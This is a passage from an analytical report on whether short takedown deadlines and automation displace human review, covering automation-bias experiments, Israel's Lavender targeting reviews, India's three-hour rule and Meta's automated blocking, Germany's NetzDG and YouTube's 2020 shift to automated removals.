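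A person who agrees with the machine hasn't necessarily followed it. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, clinicians gave 34 final answers that matched a wrong recommendation they had seen, but in 26 of those cases they had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. All 34 would look like automation bias in a log that recorded only final decisions.

Planted errors avoid several of these problems because the tester knows the right answer, but the test needs a lot of them. With only ten, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors still has a 15% chance of catching at least nine. Planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and a reviewer who learns to recognise them will do better on the test than at work. Doubtful cases, such as a political joke that might be unlawful, may have no agreed answer to test against.

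The tester also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who overturns everything catches every planted error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* records four outcomes separately: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. An audit of human review could do the same by mixing planted errors with cases the machine is known to have decided correctly.

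### Twenty seconds for a target

The best-known figure for how long reviewers spend on each case comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked people as suspected militants. One of the six Israeli intelligence officers he interviewed described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

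The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists. It said its systems are tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to check independently whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

If the officers' account is accurate, they were rubber-stamping. What they checked is stronger evidence of this than the 20 seconds they took, because checking that a target is male misses almost every man identified by mistake. The army's reply describes what its rules require, but an officer can break such a rule while appearing to follow it. It would help to know what share of targets the officers rejected, since with an error rate of 10%, a careful reviewer should have rejected about one in ten.

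The case is weaker evidence about deadlines because no response-time mandate required a decision in 20 seconds. The officers said their superiors pressured them to produce more targets, and that pressure seems to have set the pace.

### Do the findings apply to trained staff?

Most of these experiments used members of the public who had a few minutes' practice. Trained people probably resist bad advice somewhat better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 76%, so the tutors' expertise gave them only limited protection.

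Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI. They measured reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), and it fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15. The ten-second limit raised reliance by about the same amount, from 0.48 to 0.54. These are rough estimates because the study had only 28 participants, but they suggest that time pressure can undo some of the benefit of experience.

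Hua and colleagues note, however, that people who check faces for a living can be no better at it than beginners, although specialist facial examiners are better. Professionals also don't always work under time pressure. According to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, which deals with Italy's automatic image recognition system, trained operators can usually take their time and check again. Their pressure comes from being responsible for the consequences, which an online experiment can hardly reproduce. Time pressure at border control is closer to that in experiments, with reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

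The form of time pressure differs too. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually hurried by the number of cases waiting, not by an on-screen countdown. A content moderator with a three-hour limit and a long queue is in much the same position. The moderator also works under this pressure for a whole shift, while the experiments lasted less than an hour.

A bigger difference is that the alien puzzles put everything a person needed on the screen, as Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge. The face-matching and tumour tasks also came with all their material, so extra time in any of these tasks only gave people longer to look and think. A reviewer of a removal order may also need time to find things out. If the deadline leaves no time for that, the reviewer decides without information that skill cannot replace. The harm of hurry may therefore be smaller than the experiments suggest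 for specialists doing familiar visual work, and it is probably larger for legal and contextual judgments.

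## What happened when India cut its takedown deadline to three hours?

On 10 February 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology announced amendments that cut the takedown deadline from 36 hours to three, effective 20 February. The amendments also required large platforms to search automatically for copies of material they had already removed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 41,357 items in India in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Most of the increase almost certainly came from the requirement to search for copies, while the shorter deadline had a smaller effect that is harder to detect.

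### The two new duties

The amendments also cut the limit for complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two. None of the shorter limits appeared in the ministry's October 2025 draft, according to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's summary. That draft mainly concerned labels for AI-generated material. Platforms therefore had ten days to prepare, which may be enough to reconfigure software but hardly enough to hire and train reviewers in a dozen languages.

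Rule 4(4) now requires platforms with more than five million registered users in India to use automated tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they removed after an official notice. They previously had only to "endeavour" to use such tools (Sinha 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*).

The rule also requires "appropriate human oversight" and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias, according to *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026). A platform could plausibly satisfy this with a human over the loop, who studies the tool's overall performance. Nobody would then have to look at a particular copy before it is removed.

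JSA adds that a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes material to comply with the rules, even if an automated tool removes it. So a platform might lose its legal protection by removing a post late, but not by removing one hastily. This can give platforms an incentive to remove posts without reading them.

### Safe harbour and the Sahyog portal

Indian law gives the government two main ways to get a post taken down. One is Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets it order platforms to block content on narrow grounds, such as national security and public order. Sinha writes that when the Supreme Court upheld this power in 2015, it relied on the law's safeguards, which include written reasons and a chance for the affected speaker to be heard.

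Section 79(3)(b) takes away a platform's safe harbour if the platform fails to remove unlawful material promptly after the government flags it. In 2023 the government began letting federal and state agencies, including the police, send notices under this section about content that breaks any law. In 2024 it launched Sahyog, a home ministry website that carries the notices to platforms. The Indian news site The Wire reports that officials can upload links to it in bulk. Elon Musk's company X calls Sahyog a "censorship portal" and has challenged it in court.

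A parliamentary panel found that no platform had ever lost safe harbour, although some had complied late, according to ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* news page. But India is Meta's largest market by users, with more than 500 million, so even a small chance of liability for what they post could worry the company a great deal.

Meta was already deferring to notices when the deadline was 36 hours. Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India* describes two AI-generated videos from the opposition Congress party that showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani. Meta said the videos didn't break its own standards, but it restricted them after the Delhi police sent notices, because ignoring those could jeopardise its safe harbour. Someone at Meta had presumably looked at the videos and may have had enough time to judge them, but apparently had little practical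 authority to refuse.

Elsewhere, review does change what Meta removes. According to Meta's *Case studies*, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded in August 2026 that the company restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles, many of them critical of the government. Meta restricted 23, and only temporarily. If Indian notices now take effect without anyone at Meta reading them, the company has given up the chance to be similarly selective in India.

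### Did Meta stop reading the notices?

The claim that the three-hour deadline displaced human review comes mainly from a report in The Indian Express. According to The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, which retells that report, Meta connected its systems to the Sahyog portal to meet the deadline, so content that officials flag there can come down automatically, without a separate human review. Several later articles repeat this but add little independent evidence.

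According to The Wire, a company source told The Hindu, another newspaper, that India had joined the "limited countries" where Facebook and Instagram restrict content automatically and at scale. Meta uses the same phrase in its transparency report for countries whose laws require this. But automatic restriction could refer to the search for copies, so The Hindu's report doesn't confirm that notices from Sahyog go unread.

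The government disputes the Express's account. On 20 August, its Press Information Bureau (PIB) called an article misleading for claiming that Meta had automated blocking to meet the three-hour limit, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). Mishra's *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (2026; a lakh is 100,000) reports that the PIB said Meta itself had asked for the connection to Sahyog and that it dated from 2025. In July 2025, India's solicitor general told a court that Meta had not yet joined the portal, according to Sharma's *Meta not yet on Sahyog portal* (2025). If both statements are right, Meta connected in the second half of 2025, before the ministry announced the three-hour limit.

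This is good evidence that the deadline did not cause the connection, but it doesn't show when, or whether, staff stopped reading notices. Meta could have connected in 2025 to get notices to its reviewers faster, then let software act on them in 2026 when the deadline shortened. Testing this would require knowing what share of notices Meta's staff read before and after 20 February, but Meta's transparency report counts restrictions, not reviews.

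A rough estimate suggests that staff could have kept up. The PIB said officials sent about 298,000 links for removal between March and July, or about 81 an hour. Even if every link had gone to Meta, that is fewer than the 100 notices an hour that 11 reviewers could handle comfortably in the earlier worked example. If each link needed an hour of a lawyer's time instead of six minutes, Meta would need roughly 350 full-time employees and some spare capacity, which would be expensive but which a company of its size could afford.

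The notices came in bursts that the average doesn't show. The Wire reports that an official told the Express a "considerable share" of them came while student protests were gathering momentum. A three-hour limit could therefore have made careful review impractical on the busiest days, but it doesn't explain why Meta would stop reading notices on ordinary days. If the Express is right, a more likely explanation is that Meta saw little point in paying people to read notices it would comply with anyway.

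### What the different totals count

The figures in news reports about Indian takedowns measure different things over different periods:

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,312 | October 2024 to October 2025 | Orders sent through Sahyog to 19 platforms |
| About 195,000 | March to July 2026 | Orders sent to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube |
| About 298,000 | March to July 2026 | Links that officials sent for removal |
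| 41,357 | July to December 2025 | Items Meta restricted in India under local law |
| 5.44 million | January to June 2026 | Items Meta restricted in India under local law |
| More than 65,000 | January to June 2026 | Items in India covered by formal removal requests to Google |

The figure of 195,000 orders comes from the Express, which reported that nearly 100,000 went to Instagram, around 80,000 to Facebook and nearly 15,000 to YouTube. The News Minute notes that one order can cover hundreds of posts or accounts. But if the PIB's total of 298,000 links is right, the average was at most about 1.5 links per order. Either most orders named a single link, or the Express counted links on the three platforms as orders.

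According to the PIB, state governments sent 244,000 of the 298,000 links, or 82%, though some headlines attribute all these orders to the Union (national) government. Most of the remaining links seem to have come from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a national body that sent 51,000.

The comparison with 2,312 earlier orders also exaggerates the growth. Official demands did grow, but probably by far less than the two-hundredfold rise it implies, from about six orders a day to 1,275. Meta was outside the portal for much of the earlier period, and officials had other ways to reach platforms. The News Minute cites a home ministry report that counted more than 111,000 pieces of content blocked under Section 79(3)(b) by March 2025, some of them through Sahyog.

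Meta's figures cover posts and accounts it restricts because of local law, not material it removes for breaking its own rules. The 5.44 million items are more than 130 times the total for the previous six months. Surya and Usmani calculate in *Blocked, never told why* that they are also 194 times the total for the same months of 2025.

### Deadline or copying duty?

Both rules took effect on the same day, so comparing Meta's totals before and after can't separate their effects, but the official count of links can be used to separate them roughly. Even if all 298,000 links had pointed to Facebook or Instagram, and Meta had acted on all of them by the end of June, they would make up only about 5.5% of the 5.44 million items. The count leaves out January and February, but officials would have had to send millions of links in those two months to account for most of the items.

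Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to more legal requests. Companies have an interest in blaming the law for unpopular removals, but Meta's explanation fits the figures, which show at least 18 restrictions for every link that officials sent. The duty to act on copies requires a platform to look for posts that nobody has reported, which a deadline for obeying notices gives it no reason to do.

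The 130-fold increase is almost no evidence that short deadlines displace human review. Before February, most of these copies would have stayed online, unseen by any reviewer, unless somebody reported them. The duty to remove copies created millions of new decisions, which software made from the start.

Meta restricted 20.6 million items in Indonesia in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as in India, but it says more than 20 million concerned gambling. A large number of automatic restrictions can therefore come from a single kind of material, and is weak evidence of political censorship on its own. Meta hasn't said what the Indian copies contained, only that they were identical to items it had already restricted.

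Official demands were also growing for reasons unrelated to either rule. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) cites figures from The Hindu that show government orders led Meta to take down three times as much content in the first half of 2025 as in the same months of 2023. Google's 65,000 items in the first half of 2026 were its highest total ever in India. That figure counts requests, so it excludes copies that Google's software finds by itself. A shorter deadline might make notices more useful and so encourage officials to send more, but the earlier rise suggests that many would have come anyway.

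At most, the deadline affected how Meta handled the few hundred thousand links that officials sent. It presumably made Meta act on them faster, and it may have shortened or ended whatever review they had received. The copying duty caused the rest of the increase.

The two rules make each other's mistakes worse. Suppose a person reading all 298,000 links would have rejected 1% of them, or 2,980, as plainly mistaken. At 18 restrictions per link, failing to catch those would lead to about 54,000 wrongful restrictions. An exact copy may also be lawful when the original was not, for example when a news channel shows part of an unlawful video to report on it. Software that matches files can't distinguish the two uses, and an official who approved the first removal never considered the second use.

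### Disputed removals

In May, opposition politicians complained that Meta had blocked posts about C. Joseph Vijay, the new chief minister of Tamil Nadu. One was a short video of him with Rahul Gandhi, the Congress politician who leads the opposition in the lower house of parliament. Meta cited the IT rules when it blocked the video, but restored it after criticism. The ministry said the removal was Meta's internal error and had nothing to do with the government, according to Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site. If the ministry was right, a notice citing the law doesn't prove that an official requested the removal.

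In July, Meta restricted a video of Modi addressing students, then restored it within hours and apologised, citing a technical error. The ministry summoned the company. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, did not fully accept the explanation, and the ministry asked Meta to ring-fence verified accounts, according to *MeitY Summons Meta Over PM Modi's Post Removal* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta writes to govt, assures stricter checks for prominent accounts* (2026) reports that Meta then promised additional oversight for posts by the prime minister and other prominent accounts. These users were already the best placed to get mistakes corrected.

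People with less influence often couldn't find out what had happened. After a protest on 20 July, Instagram temporarily blocked access in India to the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement behind the student protests. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports that by mid-October the digital rights group SFLC.in had documented more than 200 removed posts connected with the protests. Meta usually tells users which authority requested a restriction, but not in India and several other places, because of "legal obligations and regulatory considerations".

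This secrecy makes it hard to tell what caused a particular mistake. A post might disappear because an official flagged it, software matched it to an earlier removal, or Meta's own moderators or systems made an error. For example, Meta took down *The Wire*'s English report about Kashmiri survivors of pellet guns from Facebook and Instagram, but a Hindi translation stayed up on Instagram. This would make sense if software or staff had acted on specific links without considering what the article said, though it doesn't show who chose the links.

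The Indian Youth Congress, the Congress party's youth wing, has assembled the most detailed evidence that Meta's software catches more than exact copies. Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta restricted a series of the group's posts, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation handed to Gandhi and a tribute to his father. The organisation says the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common. The messages sent with the restrictions mentioned an automated system and legal requirements but no order.

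A tool that finds only identical material should not flag a post because it contains a name. It might flag a photograph if Meta had already removed a post containing the same image, which could explain some of these cases but not all. Alt News also found that Instagram repeatedly removed a post mentioning Burhan Wani, a Kashmiri militant, and restricted a fact-check that used the word "Khalistani", which refers to a Sikh separatist movement. Those cases look more like keyword filtering. According to Sinha, Meta has described its Indian system as an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining.

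Complaints like these can't establish an error rate, because people rarely publicise the removal of a gambling advertisement or a fraudulent investment offer. But at this scale, even a very accurate system makes many mistakes. If only one in a thousand of Meta's restrictions was wrong, the company would have wrongly restricted about 5,400 items in six months.

### The August request for a human in the loop

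Between 5 and 10 August, Indian officials met senior Meta executives and asked them to keep a human involved in takedowns, not leave them to AI alone. Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reports the request, relying on unnamed officials. The officials were complaining about something other than the three-hour deadline.

The officials' main example was a government department's Facebook post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives. They said Meta's software removed the post because of that phrase, without detecting that it described a police success. They blamed Meta's own moderation, which used AI trained to detect fixed keywords, and compared it with X's enforcement of its own community standards. No legal notice had required the removal, so the three-hour deadline did not apply.

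The request is still relevant to the deadline because officials accepted that software can misread a post and that a person might catch the mistake, and both points apply equally to a post that a police officer has flagged. Yet the government did not offer Meta more time to act on the notices. During the same period, it also asked the company to detect and remove deepfakes, altered images and misleading posts faster, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt asks Meta to revamp algorithms, curb spread of propaganda* (2026).

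### The government's reasons for speed

The government has a serious case for acting quickly. The PIB said that over the past two years, most of the unlawful content flagged by I4C involved international financial fraud, child sexual abuse material, or offences against women and children. There is often little to debate about removing such material, and delay can do serious harm. People can lose their savings to a fraudulent investment page in an afternoon, and an intimate image can spread to thousands of people before a 36-hour deadline expires.

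The PIB also estimated that Meta's users in India produce 78,703 pieces of content every 68 seconds, the average time between orders in the Express's report, and said it was reasonable to expect that one of them might be unlawful. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the number of orders as proof of abuse, but it doesn't show whether officials chose the right posts. The description of I4C's work also doesn't cover the 82% of links that came from state governments.

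The government also says that people on its own side review the notices. The PIB said in a statement, quoted in Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026), that only authorised officers may send them and that ministries and state governments review them periodically. The ministry had also tightened the safeguards on notices in November 2025, according to Digital India, a government website. So a person may well decide that a post should be removed even if nobody at Meta reads the notice. But that decision then gets no second opinion from outside the government, which matters most when the post criticises the government.

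### The court cases

Several legal challenges to the system are under way, but none has produced a final ruling on it. In August, the Supreme Court paused the cases about Sahyog in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts, including those brought by X and the comedian Kunal Kamra. Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) reports that the government wants the Supreme Court to decide them together, along with the validity of Section 79(3)(b). In October, a High Court held that natural justice requires notice to users affected by takedown orders, although the rules don't require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

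Two newer petitions in the Delhi High Court concern automated blocking. LiveLaw, a legal news site, wants Meta to restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings and has challenged Rule 4(4). LiveLaw (2026) reported that the court issued notice on 19 November, meaning that it asked the other parties to respond but has not yet decided the case.

The Indian Youth Congress filed its petition on 25 November against Meta and two ministries. The group argues that Meta's system suppresses lawful political speech, and it asks the court to strike down Rule 4(4), which requires automated blocking. Congress is particularly worried about losing access to voters before state elections in early 2027. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January. Even if the court struck down the rule, platforms would still have to act on each official notice within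 three hours.

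## What have removal deadlines done in Europe and the United States?

India shortened its deadline and added a copying duty on the same day, so their effects are hard to measure separately. European countries and the United States have tried deadlines ranging from one hour to several days, and Germany required platforms to publish what they did under its rule. At least for YouTube, the German record is evidence against the claim that deadlines displace human review, because the company met a 24-hour limit with a team of human reviewers.

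| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) | 24 hours for obviously unlawful content, normally seven days for the rest | A complaint | Gave way to the Digital Services Act in 2023–24 |
| France's Avia law | 24 hours for obviously unlawful hate speech, one hour for terrorist and child abuse material | A complaint, or an official demand for the one-hour limit | Deadlines never took effect |
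| EU terrorist content regulation | One hour | A removal order from a national authority | In force since June 2022 |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | No fixed time ("expeditiously") | Knowledge of unlawful content, often from a notice | In force for all platforms since February 2024 |
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown, or their representative | Enforceable since 19 May 2026 |
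| UK Crime and Policing Act | As soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours | A report from the person shown, or their representative | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The EU has dropped fixed-hour removal deadlines for unlawful speech in general, and the newest deadlines, in the US and Britain, cover only intimate images shared without consent.

The American 48-hour rule gives a platform more reason than the British one to remove a doubtful image without reviewing it. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a British platform must run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the limit, so a single late decision is not necessarily a breach. The platform may also leave an image up if it believes the image isn't intimate or the person reporting it isn't entitled to do so. An American platform risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's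 *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), and US law protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

### How YouTube met a 24-hour limit

In the first half of 2018, Twitter (now X) received about 265,000 complaints under the NetzDG and acted on 10.8% of them, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. YouTube received about 215,000 and acted on 27.1%. Twitter made 97.9% of its removals and blocks within 24 hours, and YouTube made 93% of its own in that time.

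Facebook reported only 1,704 complaints, largely because its NetzDG form was hard to find. German authorities fined the company €2 million in 2019 for an incomplete report. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the first NetzDG reports, concludes that they give no factual basis for reassessing the law.

Later reports give more detail about the reviewers. The last half-yearly report in Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law* covers 193,131 reported items, of which YouTube removed or blocked 30,870 (16%). The company had 61 reviewers for these complaints, working in two shifts every day of the year. If each worked 125 eight-hour days in the half-year, they had 61,000 hours in total, or about 19 minutes per item. That is an upper limit because it ignores breaks and training, but it is far more than the few seconds Wagner described for Facebook's outsourced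 moderators.

Reviewers saw the context, such as a video's description and the channel's other uploads. They had legal training about every six months and could pass difficult complaints to senior colleagues, then to YouTube's lawyers, then to an outside firm. A separate team rechecked about 30% of the previous week's decisions. Google had an interest in describing its process favourably, but the 16% removal rate supports the description, because a team that approved every complaint to save time would have removed much more.

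A 24-hour deadline did not force a large company to give up human review. The volume was manageable, and the rule allowed seven days for doubtful cases. The threat of fines was also weaker than the €50 million maximum suggests. Besides the Facebook fine, the main one was against the messaging service Telegram in 2022, for lacking proper complaint channels and a legal contact in Germany. Neither fine was for removing a particular post late.

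YouTube rarely sought outside help with the hardest cases. Out of 193,131 items, it asked outside lawyers about two and sent 12 to a self-regulation body. It classified 7,000 items as unlawful and removed 6,184 of them, or 88%, within 24 hours. For defamation and insults the figure was 91%, although Google says only a minority of such cases are obviously illegal. Reviewers may have rushed some of these decisions. Or they may have removed the obvious insults quickly and left the doubtful ones up, in which case the mistakes would mostly be unlawful posts that stayed online. The figures don't show which happened, because they give the time taken only for items that YouTube removed.

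YouTube's reviewers also avoided much of the legal work. Of the items they removed, they took down 96% worldwide for breaking the platform's own guidelines, though some of these also broke German law. They blocked 1,203 solely under German law. HateAid's *Transparency reports* describes the same pattern across platforms. People still made the decisions, but they mostly applied company rules against hate speech, which are easier and faster to apply than the German criminal code.

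Platforms have kept this habit since the German deadline ended. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that platforms attribute more than 99% of the decisions in the EU's public database to their own terms, partly because this lets them avoid a legal review. Enarsson's figure of 49% for fully automated decisions therefore reflects how platforms enforce their own rules much more than how they answer legal notices.

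Platforms have also kept responding quickly without a fixed deadline. In 2022, they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours, according to their reports under the German and Austrian laws. In 2024, under the DSA, most reported a median response time to notices of less than a day. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that platforms slowed down much.

### Did the German deadline cause over-removal?

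The German government's own evaluation, published in September 2020, credited the NetzDG with a clear share of the improvement in how platforms handled complaints, according to *JUSTICE*, a magazine for Jewish lawyers. It found no firm evidence of over-removal. Critics of the law can point to a later report by The Future of Free Speech, a research group that collected comments from Facebook and YouTube for two weeks in the summer of 2023. Truong and colleagues reproduce its figures:

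| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

Over-removal means taking down material that breaks neither the law nor the platform's rules, so these figures don't measure it. Much of what disappeared could have been spam or abuse that was legal but against those rules, and the count includes comments that their authors deleted themselves.

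The comparison between countries is more useful, since Germany still had its 24-hour limit at the time and Sweden and France had no equivalent. On Facebook, comments disappeared about as often in Germany as in Sweden, and less often than in France. On YouTube, they disappeared almost three times as often in Germany as in Sweden. If the deadline had a large effect, it should appear on both platforms. The deadline may well have had a smaller effect, or one confined to YouTube, but the comments also came from different pages with different readers and moderators.

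Platforms also left a good deal of illegal content online. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material, points out that nobody systematically monitored what stayed up. A company could therefore report removing nearly all the illegal content it knew about while plenty remained.

### The French ruling and the time courts take

The French parliament passed the Avia law in May 2020, and the Constitutional Council struck down its main deadlines the following month. The law would have required platforms to remove terrorist or child abuse material within an hour of an official demand. The Council objected that only the authority making the demand decided whether the material was unlawful, and that a platform could not get a judge's ruling before the hour was up.

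The Council's objections to the 24-hour limit for hate speech were closer to the cost argument for removing posts unread. The law involved no judge, the offences could be technically difficult to assess, and a platform risked a penalty for each failure. The Council concluded that platforms would have an incentive to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was obviously unlawful. This was a prediction, because the rule never took effect. YouTube's German figures suggest that it would be too pessimistic for a law that allows seven days for hard cases and ties penalties to systematic failure, but the Avia law did neither.

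Courts take much longer over the same kind of speech. In September 2019, a Berlin court held that 22 abusive Facebook comments about the Green politician Renate Künast were not criminal insults. It reversed its decision on six of them in January 2020, and in March a higher court ruled that another six were insults. The Federal Constitutional Court found fault with the decisions on the remaining ten in December 2021, and in October 2022 the higher court ruled that those were insults too. Künast was seeking the identities of the people who wrote the comments, not removal, but the judges had to decide whether the comments were insults under the criminal code, as a reviewer had to under the NetzDG.

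The judges took three years to decide a question that YouTube's reviewers usually answered within a day. Most of that time was waiting and procedure, and German courts can issue urgent orders within days. But if judges with full written arguments first accepted none of the comments and eventually all of them, more time would not have given a reviewer a reliable answer either. A longer deadline helps most when a reviewer can find the missing information, such as who a nickname refers to.

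### One hour for terrorist content

The EU adopted a one-hour limit in 2021, less than a year after the French ruling. Under its terrorist content regulation, a national authority first examines the material, then sends the platform an order with reasons, which the platform must carry out within an hour. If the authority has never sent that platform an order, it must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours in advance, which partly addresses Mozilla's concern about small services. A platform or user can ask the authority in the platform's home country to scrutinise an order from abroad, and that authority has 72 hours to decide.

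In August 2022 the French Constitutional Council accepted the law that applied this regulation in France. The removal limit was still an hour, but a platform or user could now challenge an order in an administrative court, which had to rule within 72 hours. The content would stay offline until the court ruled, so this review is fast but comes after removal.

Authorities have used the power sparingly. The European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, or fewer than five a week across the EU, and said that platforms acted quickly in most cases. At that rate, the large platforms could easily have a person read every order. The counts don't show whether anyone did, or how companies with no night staff managed. But under the rule, the authority is supposed to make the legal judgment before the hour begins, so the deadline displaces less human judgment than its length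 suggests.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

The closest thing to an experiment in dropping human review from a large share of a platform's decisions came from the pandemic, not from any of these rules. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let software remove more videos without a person checking them first.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
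| Removals appealed | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals upheld | 25% | 50% |

Software was the first to flag more than 90% of the removed videos in both periods. The main change was in the next step, where reviewers had previously checked many of the flagged videos and left the harmless ones up.

Users appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the appeal rate gave almost no sign that decisions had become worse. But the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, to about 50%. YouTube restored 0.7% of the videos it removed in the first quarter and 1.4% in the second. The true error rate was certainly higher than these figures, because many people don't appeal, but it was probably well below 50%, because spammers and people who knew they had broken the rules had little reason to appeal.

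YouTube said it had expected this. With fewer reviewers, it had to choose between letting more harmful videos through and taking down more harmless ones, and in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism it chose to take down more. The extra mistakes therefore came partly from this choice and partly from the lack of reviewers. A company facing a short deadline and a penalty for missing it would have similar reasons to take down more. In September 2020, YouTube announced that it was bringing back more human reviewers because the software was less precise than people.

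The episode is good evidence that the reviewers had been preventing mistakes. But no deadline caused their absence, so the episode can't show that a deadline would have the same effect.

### The case for speed

The longer a platform takes to review intimate pictures posted without the consent of the person in them, the more time colleagues, relatives or strangers have to see and save them. The platform and the person who posted the pictures lose very little from the delay. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, quotes an estimate that more than 369,000 women in the country experience this abuse each year. The estimate comes from SWGfL, a British charity that runs a helpline for victims.

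The British rule was shaped largely by people who had tried to get such images removed. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the member behind the proposal described television presenter Christina Trevanion's struggle to remove sexually explicit deepfakes of herself. Trevanion had told her, "It's too late for me". The UK government said it wanted victims to have to report an image only once.

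Some people who represent victims consider 48 hours too long. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who acted for the television personality Georgia Harrison, asked why the limit wasn't 24 hours or even 12, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. The minister responsible called the limit a "backstop" in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2026), since the law also requires platforms to act as soon as reasonably practicable. Basha also complained that many victims can't find out where to report an image. A shorter limit wouldn't help them, because it would apply only once the platform received a report.

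The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If a platform wrongly hides a consensual picture for two days, the person who posted it can usually put it back with little lasting harm. Exceptions include adult performers who lose income and journalists whose story depends on a picture. But for most intimate images, an unsure reviewer does less damage by removing the picture first and checking afterwards. This reasoning is much weaker for urgent political speech.

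### How harm falls with removal time

In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) model how much a removal deadline reduces the spread of a post. They use a self-exciting process, in which each share temporarily makes further shares more likely. They find that removal within 24 hours can reduce the harm from the most harmful posts, even on a platform as fast as Twitter.

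A simplified version of such a model shows why. If a platform removes a post at time d, the share of its further spread that it prevents is

2^(−(1 − n)d/h)

- n is the average number of direct reshares that each share leads to. It has to be below 1, or the post would spread without limit.
- d is the time between posting and removal.
- h is the half-life, the time in which half of the direct reshares happen.

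With a half-life of 30 minutes, which is illustrative:

| Direct reshares per share (n) | Further shares without removal | Prevented at 1 hour | Prevented at 3 hours | Prevented at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 87% | 66% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 97% | 92% | 51% |

An ordinary post stops spreading within hours, so removing it the next day prevents almost none of its spread. A highly viral post keeps setting off new rounds of sharing, so removing it after a day still prevents half of its spread. Cutting the time from 24 hours to three prevents another 41%, while cutting it from three hours to one prevents only another 5%. The two hours between a one-hour and a three-hour deadline might matter more for review than for preventing harm, since the platform could need them to reach a Tamil-speaking lawyer.

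Truong and colleagues reach broadly similar results with a simulation of about 10,000 linked accounts. Each illegal post has a constant chance of removal at every step, so the share still online after time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay. When the average delay is below nine hours, removal reduces both the amount of illegal material in circulation and the number of people who see it by at least 95%. With an average delay of one day, views and the number of people reached fall by only about 60%. Beyond an average of 46 days, removal no longer reduces the amount of illegal material in circulation. An average delay of one day is looser than a one-day deadline, because with that average, 37% of posts in the model stay up for more than a day.

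Real posts on Facebook left moderators even less time. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of US news pages around the Capitol riot of January 2021, found that half of the posts that disappeared in normal times were still visible 21 hours after publication, when most people had lost interest in them. After a policy change that took nearly a week to carry out, Facebook removed 995 posts that had attracted over two million engagements. The removals prevented less than 1% of the engagements the posts would likely have received in total. The study proposes that, before posts spread, reviewers check the few that software predicts will go viral, which would combine human judgment with speed.

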